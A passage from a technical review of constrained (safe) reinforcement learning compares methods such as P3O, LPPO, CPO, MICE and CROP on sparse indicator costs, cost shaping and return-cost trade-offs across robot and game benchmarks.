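A rare indicator cost has a small σ_C, so dividing by σ_C strengthens the cost gradient. In the speed example, the κ needed for the three budgets drops to 2.8, 8.3 and 42. A κ of 20 is now large enough for the second budget but not the third. However, the noise grows by the same factor, as it does with a larger λ.

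With a budget of zero, P3O's penalty stays fixed instead of growing as LPPO's does. In the earlier example of a narrow gap, where each passage earns a reward of 1 and causes 0.05 steps of contact on average, the expected penalty for a passage is 0.05κ throughout training. Without normalization, a robot with κ = 10 keeps using the gap and violating the constraint, while one with κ = 30 has reason to avoid the gap from the first update.

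### The original experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested P3O on four kinds of task, all with binary or count-like costs. In Circle, the Ant robot earns reward for running around a wide circle and incurs a cost of 1 for each step beyond a boundary line. In Gather, the Point robot collects apples, with a cost of 1 for each bomb it touches. In Navigation, a robot drives to a target and incurs a cost of 1 for hitting a hazard or a pillar, with a separate budget for each. In Simple Spread, three agents move to their destinations, with a cost of 1 if any two collide.

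The table gives results averaged over five runs for the two tasks with one constraint and one agent. CPO stands for constrained policy optimization, and FOCOPS is a simpler method derived from similar theory.

| Method | Circle: reward | Circle: cost (limit 50) | Gather: reward | Gather: cost (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9 | 46.2 | 4.57 | 0.51 |
| LPPO | 189.8 | 27.7 | 3.49 | 0.48 |
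| CPO | 214.5 | 57.7 | 3.11 | 0.73 |
| FOCOPS | 232.1 | 34.5 | 3.14 | 0.51 |

P3O earned about a third more reward than LPPO on both tasks. Both methods received the same binary cost, so it cannot account for the difference. On Circle, LPPO used little more than half its budget, which suggests that its multiplier was too high for much of training. However, LPPO ran with only one starting value and one learning rate for the multiplier, and Zhang and colleagues stress how much those settings matter.

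Neither task tests P3O with very rare violations. A Circle policy at its limit breaks the rule on 5% of steps, or 1,500 times in a batch of 30 episodes. Gather is closer to the boundary example, because a batch of 30 episodes at the limit contains only about 15 bomb contacts. If these follow a Poisson distribution, the standard error of the estimated cost is a quarter of the budget. But each bomb in Gather also subtracts 1 from the reward, so the robot has a reason to avoid bombs even when the penalty is off, whereas the reward in the running example has no such term for obstacles.

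In the Navigation task, P3O responds to a constraint that starts to matter only later in training. Early on, the robot hits many hazards but few pillars, because random movement rarely takes it as far as the pillars. As it learns to drive faster, it starts to hit pillars too. When the objective included only one of the two costs, P3O kept that cost within its budget but not the other. With both included, it met both budgets but earned less reward.

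Zhang and colleagues also varied the limit on Circle, and P3O's cost settled close to each limit they tried. Training was stable over a wide range of κ.

### A dense cost: energy use in humanoid walking

In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared P3O with LPPO on a problem without an indicator cost. They trained a 70-centimetre humanoid robot in simulation to walk at 0.1 metres per second while using at most 60 joules in 24 seconds. The cost at each step was the power of the leg motors, calculated by summing the absolute values of torque times joint speed, so the robot received information about the cost of every movement. A second constraint limited the robot's left-right asymmetry.

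Over ten runs, P3O met both constraints and used about as much energy as LPPO, but it needed more iterations to converge. LPPO was also more stable, and the team chose it for the real robot. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to P3O's weights, which stay fixed during training.

A sparse cost cannot explain this result, and sampling noise is an unlikely cause because training ran 8,192 simulations in parallel. The result is weaker evidence about fixed penalties in general, because Huang and colleagues list only one value of κ, 1.0, for each constraint. Their printed formula also adds the whole cost return to the measured excess, while the original adds only the estimated change in cost. Taken literally, the printed formula would turn the penalty on when the cost return reaches half the budget. They also estimated the cost return directly from the sampled data, without a cost critic.

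### What later methods change

Several successors to P3O try to remove the sudden change in the penalty at the budget. Agnihotri and colleagues attribute volatile behaviour near the budget to a penalty that acts only after a violation. They add a squared term and a learned multiplier so the penalty can begin before the cost reaches the budget.

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) replaces max(0, X) with a smooth curve that equals X above the budget and α(exp(X/α) − 1) below it, where α is a setting. The weight on cost below the budget is therefore κ exp(X/α), which shrinks as the policy becomes safer. In the paper's tests on simulated running robots, a low α gave more reward but frequent violations.

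Hazra and colleagues state that this leaves the solution of the constrained problem unchanged for any κ ≥ λ*, but the example with two routes is a counterexample. With κ = 3, α = 0.5 and X equal to the plain excess 4p − 1, the robot settles at a cost return of 0.80 instead of 1 and loses about a tenth of its reward. The smooth curve lowers the reward in exchange for a margin of safety, much as noise does in P3O.

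Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, object that existing methods penalize an excess the same way whether the expected cost is steep or flat. Their method combines a learned multiplier with an extra correction divided by the squared length of the cost gradient. This suits an indicator in principle, because its expected cost is nearly flat when almost every action is unsafe. But noise makes the measured gradient longer than the true one, which would weaken the correction where violations give little information.

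#### Central Path PPO

Milosevic and colleagues argue that a policy that reaches the budget too early, or oscillates around it, can get stuck in a poor solution. Their method, Central Path PPO (C3PO), penalizes an update if it uses more than a fraction w of the remaining budget. With a cost of 15, a budget of 25 and their setting of w = 0.05, the estimated cost can rise by only 0.5 before the penalty starts. P3O corresponds to w = 1 and allows a rise of 10. C3PO therefore uses the cost critic's information while the policy is still within budget. Once the policy is over budget, the two penalties are the same.

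They compared eight methods on Safety-Gymnasium with a budget of 25 and five runs per task. P3O was already competitive on the four tasks with a speed limit. With the Ant, it earned a reward of 3,122 and C3PO earned 3,043, both within budget. The large differences were on other tasks. When a racing car had to drive in a circle, P3O earned 0.9 and C3PO earned 25.9, again both within budget.

With the Point robot on the goal task, P3O reached a reward of 5.7 at a cost of 17.1. C3PO reached 23.8, but its cost of 37.9 was well over budget. A better comparison is C-TRPO, an earlier method by the same researchers that builds the budget into the limit on each policy step. It stayed within budget, with a reward of 19.3 at a cost of 23.3. An agent can therefore learn this task within budget from the same binary cost, so P3O's low reward there must come largely from the method.

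#### Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization

In *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) keep an exact penalty but solve each update in alternating steps, which brings back a learned multiplier. Their method, FCPO, also limits the distance between successive policies. They say P3O's κ is hard to tune because the policy violates the constraint if κ is too small, and if κ is too large, it avoids the boundary, where much of the reward often lies.

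In Sun and colleagues' experiments on the goal tasks, P3O earned a reward of 0.82 with the Point robot and −0.10 with the Car robot, while FCPO earned 21.28 and 23.95. However, FCPO exceeded the cost budget of 25 with both robots, with costs of 29.8 and 31.4. When they varied FCPO's penalty weight from 5 to 40, its reward with the Car robot stayed between 22.2 and 24.0. They do not report the same test for P3O, so their explanation for P3O's low reward is plausible but untested.

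Their table also warrants some caution. They trained each agent with one random seed and varied the seed only in evaluation. The entries for P3O and CPO on one of the circle tasks are identical to the last digit, which is probably a copying error. On the humanoid with a speed limit, they report an average cost of 286 for P3O, while Milosevic and colleagues report 4.2 with the same nominal budget. A gap that large suggests that P3O's results depend heavily on its settings and implementation.

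## Experiments that change the cost signal and keep the learner

LPPO and P3O can lose reward because of their update rules and settings, so a low score from either is not enough to determine how much harm the indicator cost did. A more direct test is to train the same learner on the same task with a different cost.

*AutoCost* reports tests of this kind in Safety Gym, using LPPO and constrained policy optimization (CPO). At each update, CPO picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that are close to the current policy and have an estimated cost return within the budget. With a budget of 0.5, the average cost fell to about 0.5, but with a budget of 0, both methods still violated the constraint after training converged.

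The researchers blame the indicator cost. Their appendix, however, gives a cost for hazards, the circles on the floor, that is not an indicator:

c = max(0, R − d),

where R is the hazard's radius and d is the robot's distance from its centre. This is the robot's depth inside the hazard. Pillars have the usual cost of 1 on contact and 0 otherwise. If the printed formula matches the actual runs, the hazard cost distinguished a robot near the edge from one at the centre, and CPO and LPPO still could not reach zero violations. They failed with pillars too. Both costs are 0 everywhere outside the unsafe area, which suggests that this silence matters more than the binary values.

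### Budgets below zero

CPO and LPPO both tended to settle around the budget rather than below it, so the team tried negative budgets, which no policy can meet. CPO came close to zero violations with a budget of −0.1 and reached zero with −1.0, but its reward dropped sharply. LPPO behaved much as it had with a budget of 0.

CPO's cost estimate helps explain its response. CPO estimates a new policy's cost as the current policy's cost return plus 1/(1 − γ) times the new policy's average cost advantage. If the current policy has no violations and γ = 0.99, a budget of −0.1 requires an average cost advantage of −0.001, and a budget of −1.0 requires −0.01. The stricter requirement leaves less room to improve the reward. When no nearby policy satisfies it, CPO updates the policy only to reduce the cost.

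Lowering the budget from 0 to −1.0 changes little for LPPO. The multiplier already cannot fall when the budget is 0, and under the usual update rule the lower budget only adds η to each increase.

### Costs for approaching an obstacle

The team then replaced the original cost with three hand-designed costs based on d(s), the distance from the robot to the nearest obstacle. All three give a signal while the robot is still outside the unsafe area.

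| Cost of a step | CPO | LPPO |
|---|---|---|
| max(d(s_{t−1}) − d(s_t), 0) | Zero violations, poor reward | Almost zero violations, satisfactory reward |
| d(s_{t−1}) − d(s_t) | Violations remain | Violations remain |
| 1 if d(s_{t−1}) − d(s_t) ≥ 0, otherwise 0 | Zero violations, very poor reward | Almost zero violations, very poor reward |

The second cost fails because a step away from an obstacle has a negative cost, which cancels an earlier step toward it. Without discounting, the whole sum reduces to

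Σ (d(s_{t−1}) − d(s_t)) = d(s_0) − d(s_T).

The robot therefore meets a budget of 0 if it finishes at least as far from the nearest obstacle as it started, even if it drove through several hazards along the way.

The other two costs are never negative, and training with them removed nearly all violations. But the robot can meet their budget only by never moving closer to an obstacle, which rules out many harmless routes. CPO is designed to enforce the budget at every update, while LPPO builds up its penalty gradually, which may be why LPPO kept a satisfactory reward with the first cost.

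The third cost is also binary, and it removes violations, which is further evidence that binary values are not the main problem. Its effect on LPPO's reward may come from its scale. If the robot moves 2 centimetres per step, moving one metre closer to an obstacle adds a total of 1 under the first cost and 50 under the third, so the multiplier rises 50 times as fast. The printed formula also assigns a cost when the robot stands still.

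### A cost found by search

None of the hand-made costs worked well for both methods, so the team searched automatically for an extra cost to add to the original. Each candidate is a neural network that takes the eight readings of the robot's obstacle sensor as input and outputs a value between 0 and 1. It has four hidden units and 41 parameters.

The search began with 50 random candidates. For each one, the team trained a CPO agent and an LPPO agent to drive the Point robot to goals among hazards, and measured the two agents' average original cost. The team then randomly changed the parameters of the five candidates with the lowest cost to produce the next generation. Once more than five candidates reached zero violations, the team kept those with the highest reward.

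No candidate in the first generation reached zero violations, but a growing number did in later ones. The search took 54 hours, compared with about 4 for an ordinary training run. It also trained 100 agents per generation, so the total number of simulated violations must have been large.

The team then tested the best candidate, without further changes, on tasks that the search had not used. These tasks replaced the hazards with pillars, gave the robot a box to push, or both. The team also tested it on the original task with the Car robot and with Doggo, a four-legged robot. With a budget of 0 and no extra cost, CPO and LPPO did not reach zero violations on the Point robot's tasks. With the extra cost, both reached zero violations on all the Point robot's tasks and on the original task with the Car robot. With Doggo, only LPPO reached zero, and CPO earned hardly any reward with or without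 the extra cost.

The search result was therefore not specific to one task. But the extra cost lowered the reward of both methods, so these experiments link the original cost to the remaining violations, but not to lost task success.

A map of the extra cost shows that it is high just outside a hazard, where it acts as a safety margin. A hand-made margin three times the basic size also led to zero violations, but with much less reward. The search had an advantage in this comparison because its winner had been selected for high reward. Agents trained on the extra cost alone had far fewer violations than agents trained on the original cost alone, though still not zero.

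The extra cost marks dangerous places, but it also applies at every step, because it comes from a sigmoid function whose output is always above 0. No policy can therefore bring the combined cost down to a budget of 0, and in the experiments it stayed over budget even after actual violations had stopped. So LPPO's multiplier keeps rising throughout training, and CPO is in much the same position as with a negative budget. The negative budgets did not help LPPO, but they added much less pressure than a cost charged on each of 1,000 steps could. *AutoCost* does not separate the effect of this pressure from the effect of where the cost falls.

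### Extra cost near past violations

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, tested whether the location of an extra cost matters. Their method, MICE, stores the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. At each step it finds the ten stored states most similar to the current one and calculates

extra cost = √( Σ ξ / (l² + ξ) ), with ξ = 0.001.

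Here l is the distance between the current state and a stored one, after a random projection to fewer dimensions. A stored state identical to the current one adds 1 to the sum, one at distance 0.1 adds 0.09, and one at distance 1 adds 0.001. MICE then normalizes the result and gives it an adjustable weight. The designer doesn't have to specify the size of the robot or the obstacles, because the extra cost comes entirely from violations that the original cost already marked.

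Gao and colleagues added this cost to CPO and to a Lagrangian method with PID control, using a budget of 25 and six runs per method. MICE substantially reduced violations during training on four Safety Gym navigation tasks. Reward was similar or better, with the gains on the goal tasks with several hazards.

Another MICE experiment replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. A constant is the same for every action, so it makes the constraint stricter without steering the robot away from anything. Reward fell, and violations were more frequent with a constant of 5 than with 3. The benefit of MICE therefore depends on where it adds the extra cost, and a stricter constraint alone does not produce it.

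Gao and colleagues trace the original violations to cost critics that underestimate cost. They compared the critics' predictions with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. The critics in both CPO and the PID method consistently predicted too low during training. With MICE, the error moved toward zero.

Their explanation is that a policy trained to reduce the estimated cost favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Suppose two actions both have an expected cost of 0.3, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates then averages 0.25. This argument fits best when the method chooses actions directly from the critic's estimates, which CPO and LPPO do not. A critic could also underestimate costs because so few of its targets are above zero. Consistent with this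 second explanation, a standard remedy for the first kind of error, adapted from the TD3 algorithm, corrected the estimates less accurately than MICE did.

### The same total cost, spread over an episode

Adding a cost raises the total, so a given budget allows less of the original cost. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* avoids this by spreading the existing cost over the steps of each episode. The agent learns offline, from a fixed set of 5,000 recorded episodes per task. Each unsafe recording stops at the first unsafe step, which has a cost of 1.

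A recurrent neural network reads a recorded episode and predicts its total cost after each step. The new cost of each step is the change in this prediction, and the last step also receives whatever is needed to make the total correct. For example, if the predictions in an unsafe episode are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, the four steps receive costs of 0.1, 0, 0.3 and 0.6, which still add up to 1.

The researchers trained the same learner, BCQ-Lagrangian, on three versions of the cost: the original, the redistributed cost, and one from a classifier that predicts whether a state and action belong to an unsafe episode. The tasks were driving on a simulated highway, where coming too close to another vehicle was unsafe, and moving a robot arm around a forbidden region. Redistribution cut violation rates roughly fivefold. On the highway, the agent trained on the redistributed cost earned a return that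 did not differ significantly from that of an agent trained without a constraint (p = 0.35), but with only five runs, the test could have missed a moderate drop in return.

Maps of the highway critics show that, with the original cost, the critic predicted almost no cost except at the violation, even when the car was already dangerously close to another vehicle. With the classifier's cost, the prediction rose only in a small area around the violation. With the redistributed cost, it rose gradually as the car approached traffic.

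Mistakes in the labels also raised violation rates less with the redistributed cost than with the other two. The researchers tested this by moving the recorded stopping points by up to 15 steps and, separately, by flipping the safety labels of 20% of the episodes.

This is the clearest evidence that a sparse cost can harm a learner, because the data, the learning method and the total cost of each episode stayed the same. It doesn't cover every problem an agent such as LPPO faces. Many of the recordings came from policies that ignored safety, and the learner could draw on their violations throughout training, whereas LPPO discards each batch after use.

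### Predicting danger from distance and speed

Ma and colleagues, who criticized the indicator as a "pulse" that comes too late, replaced it with a safety index that rises before a collision:

φ = σ + d_min^n − d^n − k ḋ.

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min is the smallest safe distance, and ḋ is the rate at which the distance is increasing. The other symbols are positive settings. With σ = 0.1, n = 1, k = 0.5 and d_min = 0.3, a robot standing still 0.6 metres from a pillar has an index of −0.2. If it is approaching at 1 metre per second, the index is 0.3, so the index distinguishes a fast approach from a harmless position at the same distance.

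The constraint requires

φ(s′) ≤ max(φ(s) − δ, 0),

where s′ is the next state and δ sets how fast the index must fall. A positive index has to decrease at the next step, while a negative one may rise as far as zero. Since this applies in every state and not to a total over the episode, a second neural network supplies a separate multiplier for each state.

The safe set actor-critic algorithm builds on soft actor-critic, which reuses stored experience. Its cost network predicts only the next change in the index, which is like using a discount factor of 0. An indicator cost would give almost no warning with such a short horizon.

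On four Safety Gym tasks with the Point robot, the algorithm had a few violations early in training and none after it converged, unlike CPO, LPPO and a related Lagrangian method. It earned less reward, partly because some of the other agents drove straight through hazards. In a simulation of a car turning at an intersection, about 0.5% of steps still had a cost. Ma and colleagues attribute these costs to other simulated vehicles that occasionally drove into the car after it had stopped.

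These results show that a learner can reach zero violations when it receives a warning based on distance and speed. They are weaker evidence about the indicator cost, because Ma and colleagues changed the signal, the constraint and the learning algorithm at the same time.

### Counting the policy's bad choices

Marchesini and colleagues kept PPO as the learner and changed the penalty they subtracted from its reward. They trained a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3, to reach goals without a map. Its inputs were 11 laser distance readings and the distance and direction of the goal. In the main experiments, the robot could drive through obstacles, so an episode continued after a collision.

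The new penalty, called the violation metric, measures how often the policy would choose a bad action in situations similar to the current one. The calculation has four steps:

1. The designer writes rules that each pair a range of states with an action to avoid. One rule forbids driving forward when the front laser reading is at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the other readings and the position of the goal. Two others forbid turning left or right toward a nearby obstacle.
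2. When the robot reaches an unsafe state, the program selects the rules that cover it. It also creates a new rule from a small area around that state and the action that led there.
3. The program samples random states from the range of each selected rule and feeds them to the policy network.
4. The penalty is the fraction of these states in which the policy would choose the forbidden action.

If the policy would drive forward in 80 of 100 sampled states, the penalty is 0.8. The robot never has to visit the sampled states, so the estimate requires no further collisions. It is also accurate. For ten policies taken from different points in training, estimates from 100 samples averaged 76.0% and took about 0.05 seconds, while exact verification averaged 76.5% and took more than two and a half minutes.

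Marchesini and colleagues compared this penalty with the ordinary indicator, which they also subtracted from PPO's reward. PPO with the indicator penalty is essentially RCPO with a fixed multiplier. They also trained plain PPO and LPPO. The table gives the results in a larger arena, unseen in training, with fixed and moving obstacles. The last column divides the average cost by the average number of goals.

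| Method | Goals reached | Cost | Cost per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10.0 | 52.0 | 5.2 |
| PPO with indicator penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| PPO with violation penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 | 2.3 |
| LPPO | 2.5 | 18.2 | 7.3 |

PPO reached more goals at a lower cost with the violation penalty than with the indicator penalty. Over ten training runs, both differences are between two and three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

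An exact check of the trained policies showed smaller gains. In the training arena with fixed obstacles, agents trained with the violation penalty would have broken the three written rules in 37% of the covered states, compared with 40% for agents trained with the indicator penalty. With moving obstacles, the figures were 10% and 15%.

#### What the rules already know

The violation metric also contains information that the indicator lacks. Its rules specify which laser reading points forward and how close an obstacle can get before a robot at top speed can no longer turn away. Some of the improvement may come from this knowledge rather than from a more frequent or more detailed signal.

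Two further experiments relied less on hand-supplied knowledge of the task. In one, Marchesini and colleagues gave every range the same fixed size instead of adjusting it to the meaning of each input, and PPO still performed better with this version than with the indicator penalty. In the other, a simulated drone used only rules that the program created after unsafe steps, with none written by hand. The violation penalty again gave the best balance of reward and cost.

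Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023), in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed this second approach into CROP. After each collision, CROP creates a rule from the preceding state and the action that caused the collision. It merges similar rules and deletes all rules at the start of the next episode. Like the indicator, the penalty applies only on steps with a collision, but its size depends on how often the policy would make the same mistake in nearby states.

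They tested CROP on a similar robot with 21 laser readings covering all directions, again in an arena that the agents had not seen before:

| Method | Goals reached | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with indicator penalty | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| PPO with CROP penalty | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| PPO with penalty from hand-written rules | 8.2 | 84.9 |
| LPPO | 4.0 | 2.1 |

CROP was slightly better than the indicator on both measures, but neither difference reaches two standard errors over the ten runs. One would expect a small gain if the indicator's main weakness is that it gives no signal before a collision, because CROP doesn't give one then either.

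The hand-written rules did far worse than in the earlier study. Agents trained with them had an average cost of 84.9, even though an exact check showed that these agents would break the rules less often than agents trained with the indicator. The rules evidently did not cover some of the dangers in the new arena. A penalty based on prior knowledge can therefore be much less safe than a plain indicator if that knowledge is incomplete.

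Marzari and colleagues returned to the violation metric in their 2025 article *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which gives probabilistic guarantees for the sampled estimate. They report that agents trained with the metric visited fewer unsafe states and performed better than existing methods, on standard benchmarks and in real-world robot navigation.

### The same indicator with two learners

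LPPO and PPO with the indicator penalty learned from the same collision signal, yet LPPO reached less than half as many goals in both test arenas. In the CROP study, their costs were nearly the same, 2.1 for LPPO and 2.4 for PPO. The signal alone therefore cannot explain LPPO's low task success. In the first study, LPPO had the highest cost per goal of all four methods, so its low total cost does not mean that it drove more carefully toward each goal.

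A strict budget doesn't explain the gap either. Marchesini and colleagues set LPPO's budget to the average cost of PPO with the indicator penalty. Marzari and colleagues used the average cost of their penalty-based agents, which gave budgets of 5 with fixed obstacles and 12 with moving ones. In the first study, at least, PPO with the indicator penalty would therefore meet LPPO's budget on average while reaching many more goals, so such policies existed but LPPO did not find them. There, LPPO stayed within budget for most of training, but it never learned to navigate effectively around moving obstacles.

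The budgets are still only averages, so some agents with the indicator penalty must have exceeded the limit that LPPO had to meet. A budget from the training arenas also may not correspond to the same level of caution in the test arena. These differences seem too small to explain the whole gap in goals.

The indicator cost may still harm LPPO more than it harms PPO with a fixed penalty. LPPO trains a separate critic on a cost that is usually zero, and its multiplier responds to a noisy measurement of that cost. PPO with a fixed penalty avoids both problems, though its single critic still has to learn when collisions will occur.

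Training LPPO with the violation metric as its cost could test this. If its task success rose much more than PPO's, the problem would be the combination of a sparse cost and LPPO's constraint handling. Neither navigation study reports such a run. Marchesini and colleagues argue that the metric suits constrained methods poorly because it depends on the current policy's choices, so a cost critic's estimates would go out of date as the policy changed.

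*AutoCost* trained LPPO with a denser cost and found fewer violations but lower reward. That result is hard to apply to LPPO's task success in ordinary use, where the multiplier can fall again, because the budget was 0. Gao and colleagues' experiments with PID control used a budget of 25, which is closer to ordinary use. In those experiments, adding cost near past violations made training safer without a general loss of reward.

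## Constraint satisfaction against task success

A constrained agent usually completes its task less often than an unconstrained one, for up to three reasons. The constraint may rule out the most rewarding behaviour, so that even the best policy within budget earns less reward. This is the only loss that is unavoidable at a given budget. The training method may also fail to find that best policy, and the cost signal may be too weak for the agent to tell dangerous actions from harmless ones.

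*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) trained agents on tasks in a first-person video game, and one task helps separate the reward lost to the constraint from the reward lost to a poor cost signal. The agent fires rockets at moving enemies and may kill at most five bystanders per episode on average. PPO without a constraint earned a reward of 78.6, LPPO earned 29.1 at a cost of 5.6, and PPO with PID control earned 43.3 at a cost of 5.0. LPPO therefore earned 49.5 less than unconstrained PPO. The constraint can account for at most 35.3 of this, the gap between unconstrained PPO and PID, because PID earned 14.2 more than LPPO at a lower cost. Some of the 35.3 may still come from the signal, since both methods learned from the same cost.

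### The return-cost frontier

For each budget d, let R*(d) be the highest return of any policy whose cost return is at most d. Plotted against d, these values form the return-cost frontier. The frontier never falls as d grows, because a larger budget allows every policy that a smaller one allowed. It also never gets steeper. An agent that picks one of two policies at random before each episode can reach any point on the straight line between them, so the frontier cannot dip below that line.

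The frontier's slope is the reward gained per extra unit of cost, which is also the optimal multiplier λ* at that budget. In the earlier example with a fast and a slow route, the frontier is the line R = 2 + 2d, up to d = 4. With λ fixed at 1.9, the robot always takes the fast route, and at 2.1 it always takes the slow one. Where a frontier is nearly straight, a small change in λ can change the cost greatly.

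A method can miss the best policy within budget by landing on the frontier at the wrong cost or by landing below the frontier. The vertical distance to the frontier is the reward the method loses at the cost it incurred. Because one training run gives only one point, *SHAPO* (2026) compares methods over a range of trade-offs. In Lagrangian methods, these trade-offs depend partly on the starting value of λ.

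Nobody knows the true frontier of a complicated robot task, so researchers estimate it from the best policies they have trained. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) counts how often each method lies on such a frontier, meaning that no other tested method has both a better reward and fewer violations. An agent that does nothing can score well on this measure, because if it is the only agent with no violations, it is on the frontier however low its reward.

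### Tracing the frontier with fixed multipliers

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated the frontiers of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, all with the benchmark's binary costs. Four were navigation tasks with the Point robot, and four had walking or running robots with a speed limit. For each task, Spoor and colleagues trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. They did ten runs of 35 million steps for each value, and the average return and cost over the last 5% of training gave that value's point on the curve.

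The curves differed a lot in shape. When the Point robot had to circle within boundaries, return rose steeply up to a cost of about 20 and then levelled off. On the button task, the slope was roughly constant. For the one-legged Hopper, the curve was steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again above that. A true frontier cannot become steeper again after flattening, so some of the Hopper policies in the flatter middle section probably fell short of the best possible return, unless averaging and smoothing over very different runs distorted the curve.

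A budget of 25 can therefore be strict on one task and lenient on another. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at least one budget on a steep part of the curve and one on a flatter part, such as 15 and 40 for the Point robot's goal task.

#### Automatic updates against the best fixed value

Spoor and colleagues then read off the fixed λ at which each task's cost curve crossed a given limit, and compared it with LPPO and PID control. They used two limits per task and ten runs per method. The table gives some of the results, with average return first and average cost in brackets.

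| Task | Limit | Fixed λ | LPPO | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) |
| Point robot, goal | 25 | 23.8 (25.5) | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) |
| Point robot, push | 10 | 0.9 (11.9) | 0.6 (8.9) | 2.0 (10.7) |
| Point robot, push | 25 | 5.0 (28.1) | 4.4 (25.4) | 5.5 (20.4) |
| Hopper, speed | 25 | 1,292 (6.3) | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,444 (26.6) |
| HalfCheetah, speed | 400 | 4,089 (284) | 2,940 (315) | 3,366 (387) |

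LPPO's average cost met the limit in 12 of the 16 settings, compared with 9 each for PID and the fixed value. Spoor and colleagues rated LPPO the best method that met the limit in 7 settings, PID in 6 and the fixed value in 2. No method met the limit in the remaining setting.

So the fixed value, meant to represent the optimum, usually did worse than automatic updates. One reason is that it was an average from noisy runs and was not adjusted during new ones. On the four-legged Ant with a limit of 25, the fixed value gave an average return of −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, so some runs must have failed completely. Costs also varied widely. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, their standard deviation was 428, larger than the average cost.

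The scaling of the gradients may have added to this instability. Spoor and colleagues rescaled the reward and cost gradients to equal length, following Stooke and colleagues. On the frontier, the direction that raises reward also raises cost, so the two rescaled gradients cancel only at λ = 1. With exact gradients, any other fixed λ would keep pushing the policy toward one end of the frontier. Noise in the estimated gradients makes intermediate results possible, but it is an unreliable way to reach a precise cost.

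The comparison also puts PID at a disadvantage, because Spoor and colleagues tested only one configuration, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. At that K_I, a cost return 17 over budget raises λ by only 0.0017 per update. This slow response probably explains why PID finished so far over the limit of 10 on the goal task.

#### How much of the loss a strict limit explains

On the goal task, lowering LPPO's cost limit from 25 to 10 cut its return from 22.8 to 6.6, a larger loss than the constraint alone requires. Suppose the robot uses the LPPO policy trained for a limit of 25 in a random 35.5% of episodes and stands still in the rest. Standing still gives zero return and, if the robot starts clear of the hazards, zero cost. The robot's average cost is then 9.1, the same as for LPPO trained with a limit of 10, but its average return is 8.1. On the pushing task, the same method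 would give a return of 1.5 at LPPO's cost, compared with LPPO's return of 0.6.

The difference on the goal task is small relative to the variation between runs, but the difference on the pushing task is clear. There, LPPO with the strict limit did worse than a robot that usually stays still. The fixed λ fell short in the same way, so the automatic multiplier was not the main problem. The remaining explanations are PPO's difficulty in learning under a heavy penalty and the weakness of the binary cost, and the experiment cannot separate them. The batches did contain violations, since at a cost of 10 per episode, a batch of 20,000 steps has about 200 unsafe steps.

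In other cases, the method is more clearly at fault. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared LPPO with CPO on two simple tasks with a limit of 0.5. CPO converged to roughly the best policy within the limit on both tasks, but LPPO converged on neither. Both methods used the same cost, so it carried enough information for at least one of them to learn the tasks. The researchers suspect that LPPO's multiplier converged too slowly. They averaged only three runs per method, and on four other tasks neither method converged within a million steps.

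An estimated frontier also depends on the learner that produced it. Spoor and colleagues found generally steeper curves for the speed-limit tasks than for navigation, which they attribute to the different scales of return and cost. However, *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that changing the budget made little difference to its method on most of these tasks. On Ant and Walker2d, that method outperformed the others with almost no cost. In Spoor and colleagues' tests, LPPO's return on Ant fell from 3,387 to 2,727 when the budget rose from 25 to 400. Since a larger budget cannot lower the best possible return, that drop must come from training.

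### Why LPPO and P3O trade places

Benchmark results differ on whether LPPO or P3O is more cautious. Tomilin and colleagues tested both on six HASARD tasks at three difficulty levels, with five runs of 500 million steps each. They conclude that LPPO stayed close to its budget but often earned the lowest reward, while P3O exceeded the budget in several environments and earned noticeably more. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, which compares methods on four tasks, reports the opposite. LPPO earned high rewards with large swings in cost, while P3O earned slightly less but stayed within the limit more often.

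The detailed HASARD results weaken the contrast. LPPO's average cost was over budget in 15 of the 18 settings, usually by less than 15%, while P3O's was over in only eight, though sometimes by much more. On Armament Burden and Remedy Rush, P3O had a higher reward and a lower cost than LPPO at every level. Its extra reward there did not come from a higher cost, so LPPO must have been below the reward-cost frontier.

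The two benchmarks also measure different things. Tomilin and colleagues average the last ten data points of training, while OmniSafe plots the rewards and costs of episodes from the whole run, excluding extreme values. LPPO's cost oscillates around the budget, so its final average can look good even if many training episodes were over budget. The two accounts could therefore both be true of the same agent.

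The types of cost also differ, since OmniSafe's tests use Safety-Gymnasium's binary costs and HASARD's costs are counts or graded amounts. The last column of the table gives a rough slope for each HASARD frontier at the first level. It is the reward lost per unit of reduction in cost between unconstrained PPO and PID.

| HASARD task | Cost | Levels where P3O was over budget | Reward lost per unit of cost saved |
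|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | Weight carried above capacity | None | 0.01 |
| Volcanic Venture | Health lost on lava | None | 0.05 |
| Remedy Rush | Harmful items picked up | None | 0.26 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | Bystanders killed, plus 0.04 per point of health lost | All three | 0.35 |
| Collateral Damage | Bystanders killed | 1 and 2 | 0.98 |
| Precipice Plunge | Health lost in falls | All three | 0.03 |

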